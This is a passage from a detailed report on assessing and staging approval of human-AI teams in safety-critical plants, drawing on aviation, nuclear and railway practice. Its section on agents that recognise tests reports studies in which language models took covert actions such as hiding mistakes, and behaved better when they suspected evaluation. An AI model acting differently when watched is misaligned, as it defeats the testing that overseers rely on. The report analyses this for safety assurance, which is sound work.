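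The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, but runs by the same crew are not. A crew that habitually accepts tasks without reading the summary will probably do so in every run. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when runs by the same crew are no more alike than runs by different crews, and 1 when every run by a crew turns out the same. With *m* runs per crew, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The table shows roughly how this affects 60 runs without a failure, assuming a correlation of 0.3 for illustration.

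| Crews | Runs per crew | Equivalent independent runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| 12 | 5 | 27 | 10% |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 17% |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 28% |

Even a hundred runs by each of a plant's six crews would give less information than 20 independent runs. The plant would therefore learn more by testing six crews borrowed from a similar plant than by testing its own again.

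Dividing the runs among allocation patterns weakens the evidence further. Even a design with four named modes has 12 possible switches between them, so 60 runs provide five tests of each. If all five succeed, that switch could still plausibly fail up to 45% of the time. The company can combine the results only if it can explain why success at one switch is evidence about another.

Testers can learn more from each run by forcing rare events to happen. Suppose the AI system loses a vital sensor on one shift in 100, and the company wants to show that this leads to an accident on no more than one shift in 10,000. It can simulate the sensor loss about 300 times instead of simulating 30,000 ordinary shifts. If the team copes every time, the failure rate after a loss is probably below 1 in 100. Multiplying that by the 1 in 100 chance of a loss gives 1 in 10,000. This works only if the sensor figure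 is right and the crew does not know that a loss is coming. It also does not measure the risk of accidents with other causes, including causes that nobody has thought of.

A test that allows no failures can reject a good team. A team that fails an average of once in 100 runs has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60. O'Hara's paper also raises this problem, citing the argument that users lose out when a test rejects a system that would have been safer than the old one. With 93 runs and one failure allowed, a pass would still support a claim that the team fails at most 1 run in 20, and the chance of rejecting the good team would drop to about 24%. The company must set the number of runs and allowed failures before the test, since it could otherwise keep adding runs until the result looked acceptable.

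Simulator tests can therefore support modest claims. About 30 independent passes would support the usual claim that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm no more than one time in ten. To claim a much lower failure rate, the company has to rely mainly on protection that does not depend on the team, such as the automatic shutdown.

### AI agents that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the team behaves in the simulator as it would in the plant, but the NRC guide warns that operators may try to excel because they know someone is watching. Language-model agents, whose training data include descriptions of AI tests, may also act differently if they notice details that mark a situation as artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

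In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. They trained two OpenAI models to consider a set of principles against such actions before responding. In one of them, o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added more, so some of the improvement was probably a response to being tested.

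The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had not given a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think the results would reveal much about its normal behaviour.

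Most of these experiments look for deliberate rule-breaking, which may be uncommon in an agent that ranks alarms. But a test can mislead even when the agent is not deceptive. If the agent checks every reading twice when a scenario resembles an exam and only once on an ordinary night, it will seem more careful in the simulator than it is in the plant. More runs do not help, because even after 30,000 perfect runs, the 3/*n* rule would give a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only for situations that the agent treats as tests, not for the plant.

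A simulator offers many such clues. Its gauges may have less noise than real ones, its maintenance log may be empty, and something may go wrong every half hour. Testers can remove some of these clues by feeding the agent recorded plant data, with a real log and long stretches in which nothing happens. They can also run the same fault with and without obvious signs of a test, then compare the agent's actions. If the actions clearly differ, the simulator results would not be usable as evidence of how the agent behaves in service. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may be responding to a clue that the testers left in both versions.

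The agent's written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence, since a model can respond to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning it. A narrow model that controls a valve has no concept of a test, but it too may perform better in a simulator than on the plant if it was trained in that simulator. The company would have to compare a language-model agent's behaviour in the simulator with its behaviour on live plant data before relying on the test results. Until then, the company should give the agent only tasks in which the operators or the automatic shutdown could contain a mistake that never appeared in testing.

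## Who can assess a joint team independently?

How convincing simulator results are depends on who chose the scenarios and judged the runs. In US nuclear validation, those people may be the applicant's own staff, but other industries separate assessors from the work more strictly or differently.

### Grades of independence

IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronic systems, has three grades of independence for assessors. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources. An independent person is enough for the lowest of the standard's four levels of risk reduction, while the highest requires an independent organisation. At the two levels between, a company can choose between two grades. It should favour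 the stricter one if the design is complex or new to the company, and a joint team would be both complex and new.

These grades apply to systems that a company relies on for safety. On the hypothetical distillation unit, the automatic shutdown would need such an assessment. The AI system might not need one if the company claimed no safety credit for it, even though the AI system could cause the emergency that the shutdown has to stop.

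| Assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Is the crew's work in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety assessor under IEC 61508 | The company responsible for the system | Hazard analysis, design records and test results | Only where a safety function depends on it |
| Railway assessment body | Whoever proposes the change, usually a railway company | How the proposer found and controlled the hazards | Yes, if the change affects operation |
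| EU notified body | The manufacturer | Technical documents and a sample product, or the quality management system | Mostly through instructions and human oversight features |
| Ship classification society | The shipyard, then the shipowner | Drawings, the ship and often the company's safety management | Partly, but governments certify the crew |
| Nuclear regulator | Mostly licence holders, through compulsory charges | Anything relevant to safety, with legal powers to inspect | Yes, and the US regulator also licenses operators |

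A nuclear company pays its regulator but cannot choose another one. Customers of the other assessors in the table can usually switch to a competitor, though accreditation and government oversight limit how far an assessor can go to please them.

As written, the European railway rules suit a joint team best. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 requires the proposer of a significant technical, operational or organisational change to have an assessment body examine how the risks were managed. Letting an AI system share a driver's tasks would probably be all three kinds of change. But the assessment body mainly judges the proposer's risk management and does not have to watch a driver and the AI system at work.

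Even a regulator with legal powers can come under pressure. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing in 2025 for the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the AI industry, object to two US executive orders of that year. One extended White House oversight to agencies that had been independent, including the NRC. The other required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The deadline does not force anyone to approve an unsafe reactor, but it leaves less time for unfamiliar questions, and a joint team would raise many of them.

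### How every part can pass

Suppose the distillation unit's AI system displays "heating: standby" when it has stopped adjusting the heating but is still assigned to control it. An equipment assessor checks that the message appears promptly, as the specification requires. A training examiner uses a simulator without the AI system to check that both operators can control the heating by hand. An operations auditor checks that the company has a handover procedure and that the operators have signed it.

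All three assessors approve. One night the message appears, and the operator takes "standby" to mean that the AI system is monitoring the heating and will act if necessary. Nobody adjusts the heating, and the pressure rises. Each assessor did the job properly, but none saw an operator read the message. Similarly, no one group at the FAA saw the whole of MCAS.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed onto a very hot air pipe, in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach. The flaws that made this possible dated from the original design and from modifications in about 1979 and 1989. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

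The aircraft had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes how all three failed:

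- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft. At meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
- The project team did not read the reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.
- QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed representative to the main meeting. It then approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

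All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case seemed a formality. Each then took the others' acceptance as a reason not to examine the evidence. In human reliability analysis, these checks would be classed as completely dependent, because an adviser who does not read a report will miss every error in it. QinetiQ was a separate organisation from BAE Systems, as IEC 61508's strictest grade requires, but this separation was no use because QinetiQ did not examine the evidence.

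Checking ten hazards at random would almost certainly have exposed the unfinished work. If 40% of the hazards were open, the chance of finding none among the ten was about 0.6^10, or 0.6%. An assessor of a joint team could likewise choose a few handovers and trace each from the hazard analysis to the test results. This would quickly reveal missing work, though not necessarily a hazard that someone had closed for a bad reason.

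In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave warned organisations that outsource work not to outsource their thinking as well. He had recommended that the military bring its safety cases in-house, and wanted thorough independence in regulation and auditing. These recommendations are compatible because people who run an operation learn about its dangers by writing the safety case, and someone else then needs to check it. According to UK MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of his review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, and set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010.

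The Nimrod case shows that an authority should ask what an adviser examined before giving any weight to the adviser's signature. It is a single case that became known because an aircraft was lost, so it is not evidence of how often independent advisers fail.

### Three ways to examine the whole team

An authority could appoint one lead assessor for the tasks that people and AI hand over to each other, so that it is clear who is responsible for the interaction. The lead could demand evidence from the supplier, the training department and the plant's managers, and would have to sign a statement that the handovers are safe. The objection is that no one person has all the necessary skills. A lead who accepts each specialist's conclusion without question would repeat the Nimrod failure.

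A joint panel would bring the skills together. The international review of the 737 MAX did this, but it was set up only after two crashes. Panels are slow and expensive, and they can lose track of who is responsible. Haddon-Cave found that committees had diluted responsibility at the Ministry of Defence and that agreement in meetings gave people false comfort. A panel could guard against this by naming the member who examined each handover and publishing any dissent.

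The third possibility is to examine the AI system with its crew. Airlines already assess pilots as a crew in simulators, and requalification tests for US reactor operators also cover how the crew performs together. An examiner on the distillation unit could watch two operators and the AI system deal with a feed change, a false reading and a badly timed handover. The examiner would have caught the "standby" message if it had appeared during the test.

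The number of combinations makes it hard to examine every team. Six operators can form 15 pairs, so four new versions of the AI system a year would mean 60 examinations. Airlines avoid testing every pair of pilots by standardizing their procedures, and a plant could do the same with its handovers. If a team fails because of a weak operator, that operator can retrain while colleagues cover the shifts, but a fault in the AI system affects every crew that uses it, so the company may have to withdraw that version from the whole plant.

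A lead assessor who has to attend some of these examinations seems the best of the three options. A panel is worth the expense for the first installation of its kind, because nobody yet knows which specialist will find the problem.

DNV, a Norwegian assurance company and classification society, favours examining people and AI together. DNV (2026) announced a position paper that calls for a model of the entire system, including how the AI interacts with people, equipment and its surroundings. The paper also calls for claims linked to evidence, and for assurance that continues as the AI system and its operating conditions change. DNV has a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, but it is guidance that customers can choose to adopt, separate from the rules a ship must meet to be in class. DNV also sells assurance, so it would gain work if assurance were continuous. The advice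 is still sound for a joint team, because its operators and software will both change after approval.

### Skills and records

The assessors need to understand machine learning, human factors and the plant. A machine-learning specialist might find that the training data contain no very hot days, and a human-factors specialist might question the word "standby". A process engineer would know how long the column takes to settle after a feed change, and so whether one minute's warning is enough. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that no one professional is strongest in every part of safety competence, which includes operating experience and judgement.

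Regulators may find these people hard to recruit and keep. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could erode the skills of regulators and researchers as well as plant operators. The danger is greatest where assessors develop their judgement by doing routine reviews, because software is likely to take over those reviews first.

Assessors also need records from the plant. For each handover, the log should include the software version, who held the task before and after, when the offer appeared and when someone accepted it. For a language-model agent, the record should also include its standing instructions and the tools it could use, because changing either can change the agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Records of refused offers and of cases where an operator reversed the AI system's action are also useful.

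These records can contradict a reassuring average. A company may report that operators accept tasks within a minute on average, but if many of them accept two seconds after a full-page summary appears, they are not reading it. Managers should be careful about punishing this, because operators who expect a reprimand will learn to wait 30 seconds before pressing the button, and the log will then be useless as evidence.

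Operating records might have helped with the Nimrod too. In November 2004, the same kind of hot air pipe ruptured on another Nimrod, and the review said that rupture should have been a wake-up call.

### When the supplier withholds information

A supplier may refuse to share its training data or model because they are trade secrets. But a notified body assessing a high-risk safety component under the EU AI Act has the right to examine the datasets and require further evidence, according to *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026). The body can also obtain access to the model if other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

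These rights matter only if the law requires a notified body, and for machinery it is not always clear whether it does. The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, interpret this as covering only systems that continue to learn in use. Locherer and colleagues apply the requirement to machine learning more generally, but note that neither law defines the term.

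On the narrower interpretation, a machine with a frozen model might still need outside assessment if no harmonised standard covered it. Harmonised standards are ones the EU recognises as a way of complying with a law. Once such a standard existed, a manufacturer that followed it could avoid assessment by the notified body. The component would then also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which includes safety components only if another law requires third-party assessment. Freezing a model makes it easier to assess, but could also remove the requirement for outside assessment.

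The EU's Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Both papers on machinery predate this law, so manufacturers should check their route to approval against the amended text. Notified bodies may also be scarce, because national authorities must first approve them for this work. Locherer and colleagues say that these bodies have no accepted method for assessing AI. The distillation unit's AI system would probably not need a notified body, because the separate shutdown is the safety component.

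An assessor with no legal right to the information has more leverage if it can stop the company from going ahead. The NRC can reject an application, and according to Guerra and Khlaaf it did so when the reactor developer Oklo failed to supply enough information despite repeated requests, audits and public meetings. An assessor hired by the company can only decline to sign, and the company may then look for a more agreeable one. Plants would be in a stronger position if they wrote rights of access into the contract before buying the AI system. Suppliers worried about trade secrets could let the assessor inspect the model on their own premises.

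If the supplier still refuses, the assessor can treat the AI system as untrusted. For the distillation unit, the assessor would assume that the system will send the worst setpoint it can at the worst time, and check that fixed limits and the automatic shutdown would contain the result. But limits on a valve don't protect an operator from a misleading alarm summary, so an assessor who knows little about the model should be more willing to let it adjust the heating within narrow limits than to let it decide which alarms an operator sees first.

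The assessor should not compromise on version records, because without them nobody can know whether the approved tests apply to the system now running.

### Evidence that AI helped to write

Companies are also starting to use AI for safety paperwork. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA, which combines AI models trained on public NRC documents with the nuclear industry's operating records and corrective procedures. Its first tools answer questions and search operating experience. An engineer could use them to find a similar fault at another plant. This use is fairly safe because the engineer can then read the original report.

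Guerra and Khlaaf worry about a more ambitious use, in which language models draft the licensing documents themselves. They argue that a company comes to understand and control its risks by writing these documents. A model could produce a convincing document with subtle errors or omissions, and reviewers inclined to trust it might miss them. Checking the document thoroughly could take longer than writing it. Their accuracy figures come from 2024 and 2025 models and are out of date, but better accuracy would not resolve their main objection, because managers who have not worked through the hazards of a handover would still not understand them, even if the document were correct.

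The case in favour also lacks evidence. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence to support the enthusiasm for these uses. Guerra and Khlaaf report that they found no study comparing the costs of different ways to produce or assess these arguments, and none on how automation affects the people who supervise the work. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) says engineers should justify using AI for now, but he expects that they may later have to justify not using it. He also suggests that people may produce good safety cases because they struggle, which supports Guerra and Khlaaf's point about understanding.

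Siddique argues that authorities should qualify the whole workflow, because the same AI tool can improve a hazard analysis or make it worse depending on how people use it. Conventional tool qualification mainly checks whether a tool's output is correct, but a list of hazards can contain no errors and still lead a reviewer to overlook hazards it omits.

Siddique illustrates this with an engineer who finds 85% of hazards working alone and an AI system that finds 65%. If the AI system writes the list and the engineer reviews it in less time than usual, his formula gives 68% for the two together. If the engineer writes a list first and then asks the AI system what is missing, it gives 90%. He chose these inputs for illustration and has not measured them in real safety work.

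The 68% figure is probably too pessimistic. For it to be right, the reviewer would have to find fewer than 9% of the hazards that the AI system missed, which is a dependence of about 90% on the scale used for checks between team members. Even the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had a dependence of only 75%. With the 45% estimated for very experienced radiologists, the engineer and the AI system would find about 81% of the hazards, which is still fewer than the engineer would find alone. They would find more only if dependence were below about 33%. Siddique's conclusion therefore holds under much milder assumptions, though nobody knows the true dependence for safety engineers.

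Two hazard analyses can look identical even if engineers thought hard about one and merely edited the other. Siddique wants assessors to ask how people and AI divided each part of the analysis, whether the AI system was good enough for that arrangement and where each safety claim came from. A company could easily claim that its engineers always made their own list of hazards first, so an assessor should ask to see the dated list.

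Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, also wants a separate decision about AI for each piece of work. He divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units. An AI-generated design program had to pass 23 fixed checks before engineers could use it, while established software did the calculations. Some stress results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so the procedure referred them to an engineer instead of passing them. This is one small demonstration by the method's inventor, and he does not claim that it proves the whole workflow dependable. It does show how a company can avoid accepting a favourable result before there is enough evidence to support it.

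A second language model that reviews the first one's work is a poor substitute for an independent assessor. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different companies. If the plant and the authority both used such models, they could overlook the same hazard. An assessor of the distillation unit should therefore list the ways a handover could fail before reading the company's analysis or asking an AI system for suggestions. This takes longer, so an authority that wants independent judgement has to allow time for it, even when the company's documents took only minutes to write.

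## How can authority be released in stages, and when must approval be renewed?

Even a careful assessment of a joint team before approval is a prediction of how the team will behave in real operation. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how such predictions can be badly wrong even after thorough and costly checks. Staged approval limits the harm that a wrong prediction can do, and airlines and nuclear plants have relied on it for decades.

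### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

An airliner that loses one of its two engines has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. From 1953, US rules therefore kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine. As engines became more reliable, the FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Flights beyond 60 minutes became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations.

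FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes the conventional path to approval, which requires 250,000 hours of service across the world fleet and experience at the airline itself. FAA's *Appendix K* specifies the fleet requirement in engine-hours.

| Limit | Airline's experience with the same aircraft and engine | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
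| 120 minutes | 12 months of ordinary service | No more than 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | A further 12 months of 120-minute flights | No more than 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | Existing approval for 180 minutes | No more than 0.02 |

A rough calculation shows why the shutdown rate has to fall as the diversion limit rises. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of losing the second engine during a two-hour diversion is about 0.10 in 1,000, if the two failures are independent. At 0.03, the chance during a three-hour diversion is 0.09 in 1,000, so the longer flight is no riskier on this measure. At the rate permitted for 120 minutes, 250,000 engine-hours would include about 12 shutdowns. That is enough to count, so the FAA could control the risk of a very rare disaster by measuring shutdowns, which are more frequent and usually end in a safe landing.

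Airlines must report shutdowns and certain other faults within 96 hours. If the 12-month average shutdown rate exceeds the limit, the airline has 30 days to investigate and submit its findings. The FAA will not withdraw approval solely because of a high rate, since one event can distort the figures for a small fleet. For an airline that flies 10,000 engine-hours a year, a single shutdown would mean a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 engine-hours, twice the limit for 120-minute approval. The fault may also lie in the engine's design, but if the airline's own maintenance or operating practices are the cause, the FAA may reduce how far from an airport the airline can fly.

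Manufacturers later found a way to skip the early stages. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* describes special conditions from 1994 that allowed the Boeing 777 to qualify for 180 minutes along with its type certificate, without the usual service experience. European authorities limited the aircraft to 120 minutes until airlines had a year's experience. According to the FAA, most later approvals have used an accelerated method. Boeing (2018) shows that this method can allow an aircraft up to 180 minutes when it enters service, while the conventional path takes about two years.

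Suppliers of AI systems will probably ask for a similar shortcut. The FAA could accept design and test evidence in place of time in service because it had learned from earlier twin-engine aircraft what made diversions likely. Nobody has comparable experience with teams of people and AI, so a regulator would have little basis for deciding which tests could replace a year of operation.

### Hold points in nuclear commissioning

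A hold point is a point in a project that work may not pass without permission. Engineers first test a new reactor without fuel. They then load the fuel, start a chain reaction at very low power and raise the power in steps, often pausing near 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. At each pause they compare measurements, such as how power varies across the core, with the designers' predictions.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, can divide commissioning into stages and require its consent before each one. The licence holder must appoint suitably qualified people to control, witness, record and assess the tests. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.47 requires federal findings on off-site emergency plans before a full-power licence is issued, but not before a licence limited to fuel loading and tests at up to 5% power.

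If a result falls outside the predicted range, the reactor normally stays at its current power until engineers can explain it. Once a US plant is operating, it must meet the conditions in its technical specifications, such as how many cooling pumps must work. If it cannot meet one, its operators must carry out the specified remedy within the time allowed or shut the plant down. ONR can also direct a British licence holder to shut down a plant.

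Aviation and nuclear power draw different conclusions from a trouble-free stage. An aircraft engine does much the same work two hours from an airport as one hour from it, so the FAA could add up safe engine-hours and use the total as evidence for approving longer flights. A reactor behaves differently at full power than at 25%, so nuclear engineers check their predictions at the lower power and test again at the higher one. A joint team is more like the reactor, because the operator's job changes from stage to stage.

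### A stage plan for the distillation unit

The following plan is illustrative, with invented figures, and no authority has reviewed it. In EASA's terms, the AI system would progress from Level 1B at the advice stage to Level 2B at the final stage. The ENEOS plant in Japan followed part of this sequence when it moved from advice to direct control.

| Stage | Entry test | Limit | Measure | Step back if |
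|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running: nobody on shift sees the AI system's proposals | Engineers confirm that it cannot send commands | No effect on the column | Share of proposals that engineers find unsafe on replay | Engineers cannot explain an unsafe proposal (return to offline tests) |
| 2. Advice: operators enter the setpoints they accept by hand | Ten feed changes in shadow running, with no more than 1 unsafe proposal in 200 | Heating and level only | Share of unsafe advice that operators reject | An operator enters an unsafe setpoint |
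| 3. Action after approval: the AI system moves a setpoint once an operator agrees | Operators reject 30 out of 30 unsafe proposals in the simulator | Small changes, with approvals that lapse after a minute | Time operators spend on each approval | An operator approves an unsafe change, or most approvals take under three seconds |
| 4. Action with override: the AI system acts and an operator can stop it | Operators stop 30 out of 30 unsafe changes, each after two quiet hours in the simulator | Steady running only, with an hour of manual control every shift | Time operators take to notice a poor change | An operator misses an unsafe change or falls behind on manual practice |
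| 5. Dynamic sharing: tasks pass in both directions | Crews complete every switch between four named modes, including badly timed ones | Those four modes, with no routine handovers near a shift change | Offers of a task that nobody accepts in time | More than three such offers in the last 1,000, or any disagreement about who holds a task |

The entry test for advice counts feed changes as well as proposals, because three quiet months might include neither a feed change nor a very hot day. At the last stage, an unaccepted offer to hand over the task is the closest thing the unit has to an engine shutdown. Nobody gets hurt if the AI system keeps the task and moves the unit to its holding state, and unaccepted offers are common enough to measure.

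The company and the authority should agree on the triggers before they see any results, and check how often each trigger would be wrong. Suppose a good team leaves 1 offer in 1,000 unaccepted and a poor team leaves 5. If a team must step back after more than three unaccepted offers in a 1,000-offer period, the good team would step back after about 2% of periods and the poor team after about 73%. If the trigger were more than one unaccepted offer, the poor team would step back after 96% of periods, but the good team would also step back after 26%.

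An airline usually keeps flying while it investigates a high shutdown rate, because shorter diversion limits can close whole routes. A plant can return the AI system to giving advice before it investigates, since this might waste only some energy or product. But operators who have shared control of the heating with the system for a year would suddenly have to control it all day, with less practice than they had before. The unit should therefore go to its holding state first and resume at the earlier stage only when enough practised operators are on shift.

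### Shadow operations and net safety benefit

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 includes shadow operations as a way to gather service experience, according to mefby's blog post. The post covers only the draft's opening chapters and does not explain how long such operations should last or how much they would count. EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap and says a consolidation phase will follow, so these details may still change.

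Shadow running is safe because the plant never carries out the AI system's proposals, but this also means nobody sees what those proposals would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a safety monitor that can brake a self-driving vehicle. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, the braking may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model of the road. On the distillation unit, engineers would have to replay each doubtful proposal on a simulator, which may have its own errors.

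For each proposal, the unit's log should also include the software version, the inputs, the state of the column and the type of any error. The type matters because an AI system can make an unnecessary change or fail to make a necessary one, and one error may be much more dangerous than the other. Salako and Muhammad show that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

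Even a perfect log from shadow running provides no evidence that the AI system can deal with the results of its own mistakes, because the system always starts from conditions that the operators created. The log also provides no evidence about how operators respond to the system, because they cannot see it.

The draft's second idea is to give credit for net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, without crediting it for accidents it may prevent. As mefby describes the proposal, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could lower the system's required assurance level by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no level could fall below a set minimum.

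This seems fair when refusing a system would leave people with a more dangerous way of working. The risk is that applicants would get less scrutiny in return for a benefit that is hard to measure. A one-level reduction could move a function with hazardous failures from level B to level C, which is within the 2024 paper's cap for models trained on labelled examples. EASA would have to decide whether to allow that. The benefit also belongs to the whole team, so an applicant should have to compare the crew's results with and without the AI system, which shadow running alone cannot do.

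### How much confidence past operation gives

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how confident a clean record can make us that a system will get through a limited further period without a mishap. They do not try to prove that its accident rate will stay extremely low for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification in much the same way. About 1,000 test flights cannot establish that tens of millions of later flights will be safe, but they can help justify the first six months of operation with a small fleet. Those six months then help justify the next six.

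The calculation starts with *P*, the assessor's confidence before operation that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, each demand on the system has some unknown probability *q* of a mishap. After *n* demands without one, the probability of completing another *kn* safely is:

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + kn)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Since nobody knows *q*, the assessor uses the value that makes *R* lowest. That value is neither large nor tiny, because a large *q* would probably have caused a mishap already and a tiny one would probably cause none in the next period either. With *P* at 0.9 and *k* at 5, the lowest *R* is 0.94. Two months without a mishap would therefore justify 94% confidence that the next ten will also pass without one.

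Most of that confidence comes from *P*. For 95% confidence over a period five times as long as the record, the assessor needs a *P* of 0.92. With a *P* of 0.5, the same confidence extends for only a fifth of the length of the record, so ten clean months would support two more. Bishop and colleagues think a high *P* is plausible for simple, well-verified systems in controlled settings, but not generally for complex ones that rely on machine learning. For complex systems, they suggest a version in which *P* is the confidence that the mishap probability is below a small bound. This version is more realistic for people, who can always make a mistake, though the assessor has to justify the bound.

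The method also has these conditions:

- Mishaps on different demands are independent and equally likely.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes.
- Past demands are representative of future ones, so a summer's record does not support claims about winter.
- No mishap has occurred, since a single one would undo the confidence.

The period is measured in hours of operation, which accumulate faster as the fleet grows. If the company began installing the AI system on other columns at a steady rate, a period with five times as many operating hours would last only about 1.45 times as long in calendar time.

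Early operation is most useful for exposing mistakes in the original safety argument. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system whose estimated chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the safety argument behind this estimate is wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from doubt about the argument, which gradually shrinks as closely monitored operation continues without surprises.

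### When a new stage changes the operator's job

A stage plan breaks one of these conditions by design, because each new stage changes how people use the system. Suppose the AI system makes 10,000 proposals and 50 are unsafe. At the advice stage, operators enter each setpoint by hand and miss 10% of the unsafe ones, so five reach the column. At the override stage they only watch, and if they miss 55%, as they would with high dependence, 27 or 28 reach it, even though the AI system is no worse than before. A year without problems at the advice stage is therefore little evidence of how well operators will catch unsafe proposals at the next stage, because they were doing a different job.

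For less drastic changes, reusing earlier evidence is a partial solution. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that has a clean record in winter and is about to operate in summer. The claim to be supported is that no more than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios will end in failure. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 90%, about as much as another 120 clean summer scenarios would. Further winter evidence adds very little.

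That credit requires 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and the vehicle must stay the same. Bainbridge's work on process operators gives reasons to expect that moving from advice to override would be more dangerous, since people monitor poorly and lose skills they seldom use. A company with no grounds for saying that the new stage is no more dangerous could not use this method to claim even the 120.

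The best reply is that only part of the evidence depends on the operator's job. Gauges are as accurate as before, and the automatic shutdown has not changed. In the example above, the advice stage has already shown that about 1 proposal in 200 is unsafe. The company still lacks the rate at which operators miss unsafe changes when they are only monitoring, but it can measure that separately. This reply is persuasive as long as the company also rechecks the AI system's error rate. Once the AI system acts by itself, its changes create the conditions it faces next, and its proposals may get worse in conditions that the operators used to avoid.

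Several kinds of evidence could help to bridge the stages:

- Operators can do the new job in a simulator first, where 30 catches in a row would support a miss rate of no more than about 10%.
- The company can make predictions, as nuclear engineers do, about how often operators will override the AI system and how quickly they will notice a poor change. If they take twice as long as predicted, the company should not go further, even if nothing has gone wrong.
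- The unit can run at the new stage for one randomly chosen hour per shift while a second operator watches. The company can then compare the same people in both jobs on the same column, counting only what the first operator notices unaided.

A colleague who watches an operator for an hour cannot tell how attentive that operator will be after six months alone with a reliable machine. The company should therefore set tighter limits for the first few months of each stage and repeat its simulator tests before relaxing those limits.

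### Updates to the AI system

The team that the authority approved will change after the final stage. If every update to the AI system needed a completely new approval, the company might delay useful repairs, but if no update needed one, the approval would soon apply to software no longer in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its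 intended use. For example, the maker of a program that reads scans could retrain it for a new type of scanner, as long as the new version reaches the accuracy stated in the plan.

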